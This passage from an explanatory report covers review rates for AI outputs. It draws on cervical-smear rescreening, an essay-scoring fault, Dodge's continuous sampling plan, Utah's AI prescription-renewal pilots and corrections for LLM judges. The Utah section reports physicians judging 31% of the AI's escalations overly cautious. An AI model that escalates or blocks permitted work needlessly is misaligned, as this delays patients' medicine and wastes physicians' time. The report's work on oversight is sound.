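Results from routine use are harder to interpret. Marshall (1999), in *Improved quality-control detection of false-negative Pap smears*, reports on a laboratory that replaced its random 10% sample with slides selected by AutoPap and kept rereading high-risk cases as before. Compared with the previous year, the laboratory found 2.3 times as many missed slides in the mildest category, 2.8 times as many with low-grade lesions and 5.6 times as many with high-grade lesions. But staff reread 25% of negative smears under the new scheme (7,965 of 31,240). If they had reread little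 more than 10% the year before, the extra reading could account for most of the first two increases. Only the increase in high-grade lesions, of which the new scheme found 13, is clearly larger than the extra reading would explain.

### When weak review makes the work look good

Laboratories, like support teams, need a random sample to estimate their error rate, as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advises in *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories* (1997). An appendix, *False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)*, shows how much the result depends on which slides are reread. At one state laboratory, rereading found abnormalities in 0.7% of a random sample of negative smears, 1.5% of those from a high-risk population, and 13.6% of those from women later diagnosed with a lesion. The US rule combines random and higher-risk cases in one 10% review, so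 a laboratory must record which cases belong to each group to interpret the result.

The CDC defines the miss rate as the share of all abnormal slides that screeners missed. In its example, screeners find 20 abnormal slides among 1,000, and rereading the other 980 turns up five more, so the miss rate is 5 out of 25, or 20%. A rate above 20% may indicate a problem.

The example assumes that someone rereads all 980 slides. If reviewers reread a random 10% instead, there is about a 59% chance that those 98 slides would include none of the five missed cases, and the laboratory would then record a miss rate of zero. Reviewers would have to reread about 4,700 negative slides to expect about 24 missed cases, which is enough for a rough estimate. At a 10% review rate, the laboratory would need about 47,000 negative slides to reach that number.

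Even a very large random sample gives the wrong answer if the people rereading it overlook most of the errors. Renshaw and colleagues conclude from their 73% miss rate that routine rescreening cannot measure the miss rate of primary screening at all. In Gill's words, "The worse the rescreening, the better the screening appears to be." Gill illustrates the effect with three imaginary laboratories. Applying the CDC's formula to them, and assuming that each laboratory rereads all its negative slides, gives:

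| Abnormal slides missed at first reading | Share of these that rereading finds | Miss rate the laboratory calculates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 25% | 5.9% |
| 30% | 12.5% | 5.1% |

The laboratory that misses 30% of abnormal slides reports the lowest miss rate of the three, close to the 5% that the CDC regards as the best achievable by manual screening. Gill also cites a real laboratory that reread 200,000 tests in three months, an average of about 3,000 per screener, and found no errors by 33 of its 65 screeners. If rereading found errors in even 0.2% of tests, a screener would have about a 0.2% chance of a clean record, so it is hard to believe that half the screeners made no errors.

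One remedy is to test the reviewers. At least two Welsh laboratories slipped slides they knew were abnormal into the pile for rapid review and checked whether the reviewers caught them. A support team can do the same with answers it knows are faulty.

Reviewers cannot catch errors that don't show in the material they review. The Agency for Health Care Policy and Research estimated that about two-thirds of false negatives in Pap tests arise because the abnormal cells never reached the slide. Similarly, a reviewer who sees only the text of a support conversation cannot tell that a promised refund never reached the customer's bank.

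### The Massachusetts essays

Before Massachusetts relied on its essay-scoring software, it ran a trial in which the software rescored close to 400,000 student responses from 2018 and met or exceeded the state's criteria on nearly all measures (Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education, *Update on Automated Test Scoring*, 2019). In grades 3 to 8, a computer now gives each essay its first score, and trained people score 10% of the essays as a check. In grade 10, a person and the computer both score every essay (Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education, *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*).

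In 2025 the software gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, according to the Boston.com report *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*. A teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed the problem in mid-July, when the state had sent preliminary results to districts so that they could report discrepancies. Two essays were off by one and two points. A third had a score of zero out of seven, and a district official who marked it again gave it a six. The testing contractor, Cognia, then had the affected essays rescored. (The department said that the fault affected one or two students per district on average, but 1,400 essays across 145 districts is nearly ten per district.)

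The fault affected about one essay in 536 (0.19%). If the human check was a random 10% of essays and covered the period of the fault, it should have included about 140 of the wrongly scored essays (95% range 118 to 162), and the chance that it included none is practically zero. The expected count would be higher if any of the wrongly scored essays came from grade 10, where a person scores every essay.

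The Boston.com report does not explain why no alarm followed. The department blamed an unspecified "temporary technical issue" and said it learned of the problem during the period for reporting discrepancies.

The fault may have changed the scores after people made their comparison, or it may have affected a batch that the human check did not cover. The human scores may also have differed from the computer's without anyone treating the difference as a sign of a wider fault.

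That last failure could easily happen if the contractor watched only the overall rate of agreement. Suppose that people and the software normally differ by at least a point on 30% of essays. The 75,000 essays in a 10% check would then produce about 22,500 disagreements, and chance alone would typically move that count by about 125 in either direction. A fault that added at most 140 more would be hard to notice. A rule that sent every gap of four points or more to a supervisor might have caught it quickly, because an essay should rarely get a zero from the computer and a six from a person.

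Lowell's assistant superintendent, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, suggested that one human check for every ten essays may not yet be enough for high-stakes results. That is right for individual students, since about 1,260 of the 1,400 faulty essays would have had no human score even if the check had worked perfectly. But if people had already scored 140 of the faulty essays without anyone recognising a pattern, a higher rate, such as 20% (280 essays), probably would not have revealed the problem sooner.

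The earlier trial could not have prevented this either, because it measured how well the software scored essays when it was working normally, and the 2025 fault was a breakdown in operation. Ravipati reports that years earlier, when other states were introducing machine scoring, parents' groups asked what share of essays people would recheck and what would happen when the human and machine scores differed significantly. Setting a review rate determines the share to recheck but not how to handle those differences.

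### What 10% gives the support assistant

Suppose 5,000 of the assistant's 100,000 monthly answers are faulty and people review a random 10%. About 500 of the 10,000 answers they read will be faulty. If they recognise half of those, as the reviewers in Campinas and Goiânia did, they will find about 250 and leave about 4,750 undiscovered. Utagawa and colleagues ask why only 10% of women should benefit from a second look, and the same question applies to the assistant's customers.

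The 10% review works better as a measurement, but only if the team knows what share of faults its reviewers miss. Finding 250 faults in 10,000 answers gives an estimated error rate of 2.5%, with a margin of ±0.3 points, when the true rate is 5%. Reading more answers would narrow the margin without correcting the estimate. If seeded answers have shown that reviewers recognise half of all faults, and if they raise few false alarms, the team can divide 2.5% by 0.5 to recover the true rate. If reviewers missed nothing, a random sample of 456 answers would have been enough to estimate the rate to within two points.

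A sample this large will also almost certainly include some cases of a fault that affects one in 1,000 answers. As in Massachusetts, that helps only if someone notices the fault and then searches the other 90,000 answers for more cases.

Utagawa and colleagues suggest that rereading slides at random also keeps laboratory screeners attentive during monotonous work, because anyone's slides may be reviewed. An AI assistant does not become more careful because people will read a tenth of its answers, so a support team has to justify the rate by what reviewers find and how the team uses their findings.

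## When can the review rate be lowered, and what should raise it again?

A team can review fewer outputs after a long enough run of good ones, and should review more again when reviewers find a fault or the system changes. A flat 10% rate gives an assistant released yesterday the same scrutiny as one with a year of good answers. Factories had to solve this problem long before AI, both for goods made in batches and for goods made continuously.

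### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Acceptance sampling is a way of deciding from a sample whether to accept a whole batch. In the 1920s Western Electric made too much telephone equipment to inspect piece by piece, so statisticians at Bell Labs worked out how much of each batch to check. The tianpan.co blog post *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output* proposes the same method for the work of AI agents.

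Inspectors call the batch a "lot". A lot should contain only one kind of output, because each kind has its own fault rate. A week's answers about deliveries make a sensible lot, but if the team mixed in refund answers, the good delivery answers could hide the bad refund ones.

The team then sets an acceptable quality level, which is the highest fault rate it will routinely tolerate. This is a business decision and can differ by type of output. tianpan.co suggests 4% for cosmetic flaws in generated documents and 0.1% for wrong refund decisions.

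An inspection plan has a sample size n and an acceptance number c. Reviewers read n outputs at random and accept the lot if they find no more than c faults. Suppose the acceptable level for delivery answers is 1%, and the team reads 125 answers from a lot of 3,200 and accepts the lot if at most three are faulty. If a share p of the lot is faulty, the chance of accepting it is very nearly

P(accept) = Σ C(n,k) × p^k × (1−p)^(n−k), summed from k = 0 to k = c

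where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k outputs from n. A plot of this chance against p is the plan's operating characteristic curve. Some points on the curve for this plan are:

| True fault rate of the lot | Chance that the lot passes |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 96% |
| 2% | 76% |
| 3% | 48% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 8% | 0.8% |

A lot with a 2% fault rate, twice the acceptable level, passes three times out of four, so accepted lots can be worse than the acceptable level. That level mainly protects the producer, since a lot at exactly 1% has only a 4% chance of rejection. Rejecting every lot with any faults in the sample would be stricter, but it would also reject 72% of lots at exactly 1%. Reviewers can distinguish 1% from 2% more reliably only by reading more answers.

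When a lot fails, reviewers read the rest of it, which here means another 3,075 answers and about 103 hours of work. Customers already have these answers, so the reviewers are looking for customers who need a correction. Correcting only the four or five faulty answers in the sample would leave most of the faulty answers uncorrected.

tianpan.co argues that this is what "10% at random" should grow into, because a flat percentage comes with no rule for what to do when the sample turns up faults. That is a fair criticism. But the post also claims that flat percentages over-inspect small batches and under-inspect large ones, which is backwards, because the number of reads needed grows much more slowly than the batch.

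### Dodge's plan for a continuous stream

An AI system's outputs arrive one after another, with no natural batches. In 1943 Harold Dodge, a statistician at Bell Labs, published a plan for production of this kind. It works as follows:

1. Review every output, in order, until i outputs in a row are good.
2. Then review only a fraction f of outputs, chosen at random.
3. At the first fault, go back to reviewing every output and start the count again from zero.

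When reviewers find a faulty output, they correct it or hold it back. Suppose a support team applies the plan to refund decisions, with i = 50 and f = 10%. A reviewer reads every decision before release. If the 31st is wrong, the reviewer corrects it and starts counting again. After 50 good decisions in a row, the reviewer reads about one in ten, until one of those is wrong.

Let p be the share of outputs that are faulty and q = 1−p the share that are good. The plan alternates between full review and sampling, so the average amount of reading depends on the average length of each phase.

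Let E be the average number of reads needed to reach a given run of good outputs. Extending the run by one takes one more read, and with probability p that read is a fault and the count starts over. The average for the longer run is therefore (E + 1)/q. Starting from zero and applying this step i times gives the average length of a spell of full review:

u = (1−q^i) / (p × q^i)

During sampling, each output has a probability f × p of being both reviewed and faulty. The average number of outputs that go by before a reviewer finds a fault is

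v = 1 / (f × p)

Reviewers read all u outputs in a spell of full review and a fraction f of the v outputs in a spell of sampling. The long-run share that they read is

F = (u + f×v) / (u + v)

For a fault rate of 1%, q^50 is 0.605, so u is about 65 outputs and v is 1,000. F is then (65 + 100)/1,065, or about 16%. For other fault rates:

| True fault rate | Average spell of full review | Average spell of sampling | Share reviewed | Faulty share after review |
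|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 51 | 10,000 | 10% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 65 | 1,000 | 16% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 87 | 500 | 23% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 240 | 200 | 59% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 1,930 | 100 | 96% | 0.4% |

The last column, p × (1−F), is the share of outputs that are faulty and unreviewed. It rises with the true fault rate at first, then falls because a bad process rarely gets out of full review. With these settings it peaks at about 2.2%, when the true fault rate is a little over 4%. So, unlike with a flat 10% review, the team can promise that no more than about 2.2% of released outputs will be faulty in the long run, even without knowing the true fault rate.

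Better protection requires more reading. Raising i to 100 lowers the worst case to 1.1%, but at a 1% fault rate reviewers then read 23% of outputs instead of 16%. Lowering f to 5% and leaving i unchanged reduces the share they read to 8%, but raises the worst case to 3.0%.

A simpler way to choose f is also available, which is to decide how many faults can go out before reviewers catch one. During sampling, reviewers see a fraction f of the faults on average, so at f = 10% an average of nine go out before they catch one. That average is the same whether the fault rate is 1% or 20%, but the first catch takes about 1,000 outputs at 1% and about 50 at 20%. A team that could not accept nine wrong refunds before catching one should sample more than 10% of its decisions.

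Applying the plan to all of the support assistant's answers would take too much review time. If 5% of the answers were faulty, reviewers would read 59,000 of the 100,000 answers each month, which would take nearly 2,000 hours. The plan is better suited to a small category of answers where faults are rare and costly. If the assistant makes 2,000 refund decisions a month and 1% are wrong, reviewers would read about 310 of them, which would take about ten hours, and would return to full review about twice a month.

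### What the formulas take for granted

The formulas assume that reviewers never miss a fault. If they recognise only half, as the people rereading cervical smears in Brazil did, a 5% fault rate looks like 2.5%. They then read 28% of outputs instead of 59%, and 4.3% of released outputs are faulty, about twice the plan's apparent limit. During sampling, reviewers catch one fault for every 19 released. Inattentive reviewers also get less to review, because each fault they miss extends the run of outputs counted as good. Slipping known faults into the queue is therefore even more useful here than under a fixed review rate.

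The formulas also assume that each output is equally likely to be faulty, whatever came before it, but software faults often share a cause. This can help when a policy change makes every refund for one product wrong, because finding one of them brings back full review while more are still coming. However, 50 good decisions about the same easy kind of refund are no evidence about other kinds, so a night of simple requests could lower the review rate for the difficult ones that arrive in the morning.

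Even if faults are independent, 50 fault-free outputs in a row are modest evidence, because by the rule of three they are compatible with a fault rate of up to 6%. The plan protects customers because a single fault ends the lighter review, so a team that drops this third step loses that protection.

Finally, the plan assumes that review keeps up with production. If people read the sampled answers three days late, the assistant will have sent another 10,000 answers before the team learns that it should be reading all of them.

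### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah has written a falling review rate into its agreements with companies whose AI renews prescriptions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can suspend particular licensing rules for a company during a trial. Its first such agreement for prescriptions is with Doctronic, which runs an AI health assistant. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which carries signatures from October 2025 despite the word "draft".

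A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against a national database and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and lab tests. It either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician. It may renew about 190 common drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but it may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

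Legion, a company with a later agreement, covers only psychiatric maintenance drugs, such as common antidepressants. A summary by the Utah Department of Commerce sets out its stages, which resemble Doctronic's but include thresholds for agreement between the AI and physicians:

| Type of review | Doctronic | Legion |
|---|---|---|
| Physician reviews each case before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 250 requests; agreement must exceed 98% |
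| Physician reviews every decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests; agreement must exceed 99% |
| Physicians review a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | Random sample each month |

Two press accounts of these stages differ from the signed agreement. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will sample 10% of cases in phase two, but the agreement requires physicians to review every decision in that phase. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes physicians reviewing the first 250 renewals in each drug class, but the agreement counts 250 patients in total.

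Physician review is one of several checks. Under Doctronic's agreement, an LLM judge examines every conversation, pharmacists can send any renewal to a physician, and patients can ask for a physician at any point. Legion's system must stop and hand the case over to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

In phase two, the patient may already have the medicine when a physician reviews the decision, but if the physician spots an error within days, they can still act before a 90-day supply runs out.

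Unlike Dodge's plan, the Doctronic agreement sets no numbers for the measures that the company must benchmark, which include how often physicians agree with the AI. It reduces review in three stages but also lacks a rule that would bring full review back. The state can demand a plan from the company, amend the terms or end the pilot, but none of these happens automatically.

That matters most in phase three. Suppose the system handles 1,000 renewals a month and ten of them are wrong. A 5% sample would miss all ten in about 60% of months, and a 10% sample in about 35%. Even when a physician finds an error, the agreement does not specify what happens next.

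### What Legion's thresholds establish

Legion's first stage is an acceptance plan with n = 250 and c = 4, because the lowest passing score above 98% is 246 out of 250. As with a batch of delivery answers, the operating characteristic curve gives the chance of passing. If the AI's true rate of agreement with physicians is 99%, it has an 89% chance of passing. The chance falls to 44% at 98% agreement, 13% at 97%, and about 3% at 96%.

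A score of 246 out of 250 therefore does not establish that the true rate is above 98%, because its 95% Wilson interval runs from about 96.0% to 99.4%. Only a perfect score would have put the lower end above 98%.

The lowest passing score in the second stage is 991 out of 1,000, with an interval from 98.3% to 99.5%. Legion would need at least 997 to put the whole interval above 99%. But the two stages together are a fairly strong filter. An AI with a true agreement rate of 98% passes the first stage nearly half the time and the second less than 1% of the time. By the end of the second stage, though, it will have issued up to 1,000 prescriptions that no physician saw beforehand.

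The calculation treats requests as independent, but Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. Repeat requests from one patient, like replies from one conversation, carry less information than the same number of requests from different people.

An AI can also meet the agreement threshold while making errors that reviewers miss. Physicians in the Doctronic pilot judge each renewal from the information the AI has gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the physician may approve the renewal too, and the case will count as agreement.

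### The first five months

Doctronic's system went live in January 2026, and Utah has published results for the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026) reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians judged 31% of these escalations overly cautious.

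If those shares apply to every case, 100 requests would break down like this:

| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 65.5 | 6.5 |
| AI escalated | 19.3 | 8.7 |

Overall agreement is about 85%, but the two kinds of disagreement have different consequences. An unnecessary escalation takes up a physician's time and may delay the medicine, while an unjustified renewal could harm the patient. The state's AI office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. The 9% figure therefore matters most in deciding when to reduce review.

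The 9% fault rate is well above Legion's limit of 2%. Counting a second physician's approval as well would lower the rate to 3%, which is still above the limit. Doctronic's agreement sets no such limit. Under Dodge's plan with i = 50 and f = 10%, physicians would keep reading about 93% of recommended renewals at a 9% fault rate, and about 34% at a 3% rate. Which rate is right depends on whether a request for more information counts as a fault, and a team has to settle that definition before it starts counting.

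The figures are also imprecise. Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians supplied the data. Even if the sample included all 250 phase-one patients, with one request each, the 91% would be based on 180 recommendations, with a confidence interval of about 86% to 94%.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the cases where its system and physicians disagreed, and ranked none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who attacked the system found potential weaknesses, but the office judged that the pilot's safeguards substantially limited the risk to typical users.

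### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that every refill needs a clinical reassessment, because patients who keep renewing without one may stay on an outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

The state declined the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They wrote that Doctronic would have to show consistent safety before moving to phase two. They also invited the board to examine the pilot's data and objected that 11 of its 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting.

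The reply addresses the board's worry about the present but not about the later phases. If every renewal needs a physician's reassessment, no agreement rate could justify phase three, in which physicians would see at most one renewal in ten. The American College of Physicians takes a similar position and objects to any proposal for AI to approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time. The state treats the need for reassessment as something the pilot can test. The pilot can test it only if someone tracks patient outcomes, because agreement between the AI and a physician who sees the same information cannot show whether an in-person visit would have changed the treatment.

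The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 21 May record that the board unanimously ratified the letter in open session and voted to meet with the AI office. The chair, Alan Smith, warned that the AI's interpretation can be only as good as the information it receives, and that patients sometimes leave out parts of their history. The board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 18 June record a long discussion with outside experts about a joint working group, but no vote on suspension.

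The state has since tightened parts of the pilot. In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticised the lack of a plan for independent evaluation. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated presentation to the board, reports that an outside evaluation has begun and that the state has removed one drug from the list and strengthened the requirements for medical records.

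Seven months after launch, Doctronic was still in phase one, so nobody has yet tested the lower review rates on its patients. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) listed Doctronic and Legion that month alongside newer pilots from Nolla and August AI. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported that the expansion also covers acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. Doctronic's agreement had an initial term ending in late October 2026 and could be extended once, by up to 12 months.

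### What should reset the rate

If the system or its operating conditions change, a good review record becomes much weaker evidence about the next output, even if reviewers have found no new faults.

In the Utah pilot, for example, Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, now that physicians have called many escalations overly cautious. If it approved all the cases in that group, about one renewal in nine would be of a kind that it used to escalate. Physicians thought those cases were safe to renew, but a retuned system might not approve exactly the same kind of case. The 91% agreement rate describes the old version, so the new version's rate should be measured separately.

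Pavelle also hopes to add injectable drugs, which the company left off the original list for safety. For these drugs, JD Supra's version of the rule would work better than the one in the agreement. If the rule counts 250 renewals in each drug class, each new class would start with full review. With a single count of 250 patients, a new class could start with only sampled review.

The health-policy researcher Michelle Mello has warned, TechTarget reports, that once an institution has accepted an AI tool, the vendor may be able to change it significantly without the scrutiny it faced at the start. Doctronic's agreement provides for regular updates to the clinical guidelines and for using patient outcomes in training, but it does not restart the review count after any of these changes.

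For the support assistant, four kinds of change should raise the review rate:

- **A new model.** It may fail on questions that the old one handled well, even if its average score is higher. This includes updates that the model's supplier makes on its own schedule.
- **A new prompt.** An instruction to keep replies short could remove the warning that a refund takes ten days.
- **A new user group.** A good record with customers in one country is weak evidence about another country's language and consumer law.
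- **A new policy.** If the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, yesterday's correct answer is wrong today, although nobody has touched the software.

Only the affected outputs need the higher rate. A new returns policy is a reason to read every answer about returns for a while, but not every answer about passwords. A new model affects every answer, and reading all 3,300 a day would take 110 hours, but a staged release makes full review practical. If the team sends 2% of customers to the new model, reviewers have about 67 answers a day to read, which takes a little over two hours. The old model serves everyone else until the new one has a track record.

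The count of consecutive good verdicts should also restart when the team rewrites its rubric or brings in new reviewers, because a run of good verdicts may then reflect easier marking.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, in proportion to the risk, but leaves the review rate to the organisation. Before lowering the rate, the team should therefore write down what would raise it again, including which faults are serious enough to bring back full review on their own. A single wrong refund might be enough, while a clumsy sentence might only count towards an acceptance number. If every small flaw brought back full review, reviewing would soon take so much time that the team would be tempted to stop recording the flaws.

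## How can automated scores make a small review budget go further?

Automated scores can reduce the amount people need to read in two ways. A team can use the scores to choose which answers people read, and it can use people's verdicts on a sample to correct the scores on everything else. The savings depend on the judge. With the imaginary judge from earlier, which accepts 98% of good answers and rejects 60% of faulty ones, the best of these methods cuts the number of reads needed for a margin of ±2 points from 456 to about 250. One popular correction, applied to the same judge, gives a less precise estimate than using the human verdicts alone.

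### Reading risky answers more often

The imaginary judge rejects 4,900 of the month's 100,000 answers and accepts the other 95,100. Suppose reviewers have time to check 400. They draw 100 at random from the rejected answers and find 61 faulty, then draw 300 at random from the accepted answers and find six faulty.

A plain count gives 67 faults in 400 reads, or 17%, which is far too high because rejected answers make up a quarter of the sample and only a twentieth of the traffic. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by counting each answer as one divided by its chance of selection:

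| | Answers | Read | Chance of selection | Weight | Faults found | Faults they stand for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge rejects | 4,900 | 100 | 1 in 49 | 49 | 61 | 2,989 |
| Judge accepts | 95,100 | 300 | 1 in 317 | 317 | 6 | 1,902 |

The total is 4,891 faults, or 4.9%. The method is unbiased because a faulty answer with a 1-in-317 chance of selection adds 317 to the count when it is selected, so it adds one on average. A poor judge makes the estimate less precise but never biases it.

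The margin of error combines the two groups, where W is each group's share of the traffic, p its fault rate and n the number of reads:

d = 1.96 × √(W₁² × p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + W₂² × p₂(1−p₂)/n₂)

The margin of error for this sample is about ±1.6 points, compared with ±2.1 for 400 answers drawn at random from the whole month. Reviewers would need to read about 700 randomly drawn answers to match that precision. They also found 67 faulty answers in this sample, compared with the 20 or so expected in a random sample of 400.

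It is easy to focus too heavily on rejected answers. If the reviewers had read 350 rejected answers and only 50 accepted ones, each accepted answer would stand for 1,902 others, and the margin of error would grow to ±3.8 points. In about a third of such samples, none of the 50 accepted answers would be faulty, and the estimate would be near 3%. The most precise split allocates reads in proportion to each group's size times √(p(1−p)), where p is the share of faulty answers in the group. Here, only 15% of the reads would go to rejected answers. Accepted answers need most of the reading because there are so many of them, even though nearly all are fine.

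Every answer must have some chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct for answers that had no chance of being drawn. The team must also record each answer's chance of selection when it draws the sample. Answers that people always read, such as those escalated by a rule, get a weight of one.

### Pinterest's daily measurement

Pinterest uses the same idea with a continuous risk score instead of two groups. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the company has run daily for over a year to estimate the share of users' views that went to content breaking a given policy. User reports can't supply that number because many people don't report harmful content, and some were looking for it.

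Each item gets a sampling weight

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

where C is the number of views the item received that day and s is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. The exponents ν and γ set how strongly views and risk affect the draw, and the small constant ε keeps low-scored items in play. With both exponents at 0, every item has the same chance. With both at 1, the chance is proportional to views times risk. An item's chance p on each draw is its weight divided by the sum of all weights.

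The estimate comes from the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, which dates from 1943. If Y is 1 for an item that breaks the policy and 0 otherwise, then

estimated prevalence = Σ(C × Y / p) / Σ(C / p)

with both sums running over the sampled items. When both exponents are 1, the views cancel and each item counts in proportion to one over its risk score (ignoring ε). Suppose four draws bring up two items with a score of 0.9, one of which breaks the policy, and two harmless items with a score of 0.1. A plain count gives 25%. The weighted estimate is (1/0.9) / (1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.1 + 1/0.1), or 5%.

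When weights are uneven, one item that the safety models considered harmless can shift the whole estimate if it turns out to break the policy. Pinterest's dashboards therefore show an effective sample size, (Σa)² / Σa² with a = C/p, which equals the number of draws when all weights are equal and shrinks as they diverge. It is more useful as a warning than as a measure of precision, because it falls when weights are unequal but doesn't account for the precision gained by drawing more of the faults. For the 400 support answers above, it comes to 329, which would suggest a margin of ±2.4 points when the real one is ±1.6.

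In three policy areas at Pinterest, adding the risk score raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 compared with sampling by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day per area, Pinterest can detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5% of the usual level. It keeps the levels confidential, so outsiders can't work out how many labels the risk score saved.

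Pinterest uses a language model to check each sampled item against the written policy, because people could not label enough items every day. The model does this at about 5% of the cost of human labelling. Before a metric goes live, the model and its prompt must pass a test on a gold set of items labelled by policy experts. Afterwards, people check a random subsample of each day's items, and the team repeats the test as the gold set is refreshed. On gold sets, the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of the human reviewers' accuracy.

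The weights correct for bias in the sampling but not in the labels. When violations are rare, even small labelling error rates can greatly distort the estimate. If 0.5% of views went to violating content, and the labelling model caught 95% of it but also flagged 0.5% of harmless content, the measured figure would be 0.97%, nearly double the true one. Dobi and colleagues give a formula for correcting this but prefer to publish the uncorrected figure and monitor the model's error rates. They also report that labelling decisions and shifts in topic often cause more of the day-to-day movement than sampling error does. Collecting more labels doesn't help in those cases.

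For the support assistant, C is 1, because each answer goes to one customer, and the judge's confidence could serve as the risk score.

### Correcting the judge's own score

The formula that Pinterest mentions comes from medicine. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to LLM judges.

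Let θ be the true share of good answers, q1 the judge's sensitivity and q0 its specificity. The judge accepts good answers at rate q1 and faulty ones at rate 1 − q0, so the share of all answers it accepts is

p = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0)

Collecting the terms in θ gives p = (1 − q0) + θ × (q0 + q1 − 1), and solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

The denominator is Youden's J, the net detection rate. For a judge with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7, J is 0.6, and the correction works out as follows:

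| Judge's raw score | Corrected share of good answers |
|---|---|
| 90% | 100% |
| 80% | 83% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 70% | 67% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 30% | 0% |

The raw score is right only at 75%, where false alarms and false passes cancel out. Below that it overstates the system's quality, and above that it understates it. The correction also widens differences, so ten points of raw score correspond to nearly 17 points of real quality. A raw score above 90% or below 30% would give a corrected score above 100% or below 0%. This can happen by chance or because the error rates are wrong, and Lee and colleagues set such results to 100% or 0%.

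In practice nobody knows q0 and q1, so people must label a calibration set to estimate them, and the uncertainty in those estimates carries through. If n is the number of outputs the judge scored, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of faulty and good outputs in the calibration set, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

[p(1−p)/n + (1−θ)² × q0(1−q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1−q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

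Running the judge on more outputs shrinks only the first term. The other two depend on human labels. Dividing by J² magnifies all three, so the variance is nearly three times the numerator at J = 0.6 and 25 times the numerator at J = 0.2.

Lee and colleagues report that for this judge, at a raw score of 30%, about 200 labels, half of them on faulty outputs, narrow the full 95% interval to less than 10 percentage points. Applying their published formula instead gives a width of about 13 points with 200 labels, and getting below 10 takes closer to 360. A raw score of 30% is a lenient example because it corrects to exactly zero, and the half of the interval below zero is cut off. At a raw score of 80%, the formula gives an interval from about 76% to 94% with 200 labels, and narrowing it to 10 points takes about 600.

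Splitting the labels unequally helps a little. Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of about ten good and ten faulty outputs to get rough values for the judge's two error rates. They then aim for

m0 / m1 ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1−q0)/(1−q1))

For this judge at a raw score of 80%, the ratio is 0.43, so 200 labels would go to about 60 faulty outputs and 140 good ones. This split makes the interval about a tenth shorter than an equal split would.

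A support team will find this advice hard to follow, because it can't tell which answers are faulty without reading them. At a 5% fault rate, the team would have to read about 1,200 randomly sampled answers to find 60 faulty ones. It could find them much faster among the answers the judge rejected, but those include no false passes (faulty answers the judge accepted), so the team would still have to read accepted answers and weight the results.

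Human labels can also be used to estimate the error rate directly. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge is the better choice. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% when half the outputs are good, which is the most favourable case, and about 96% when 95% are good. The researchers tested seven current judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. None was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark.

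The imaginary judge is not nearly accurate enough to help. With 456 randomly chosen labels, the Rogan–Gladen correction would give a margin of ±2.8 points, while counting the faults in those 456 answers gives ±2.

### Prediction-powered inference

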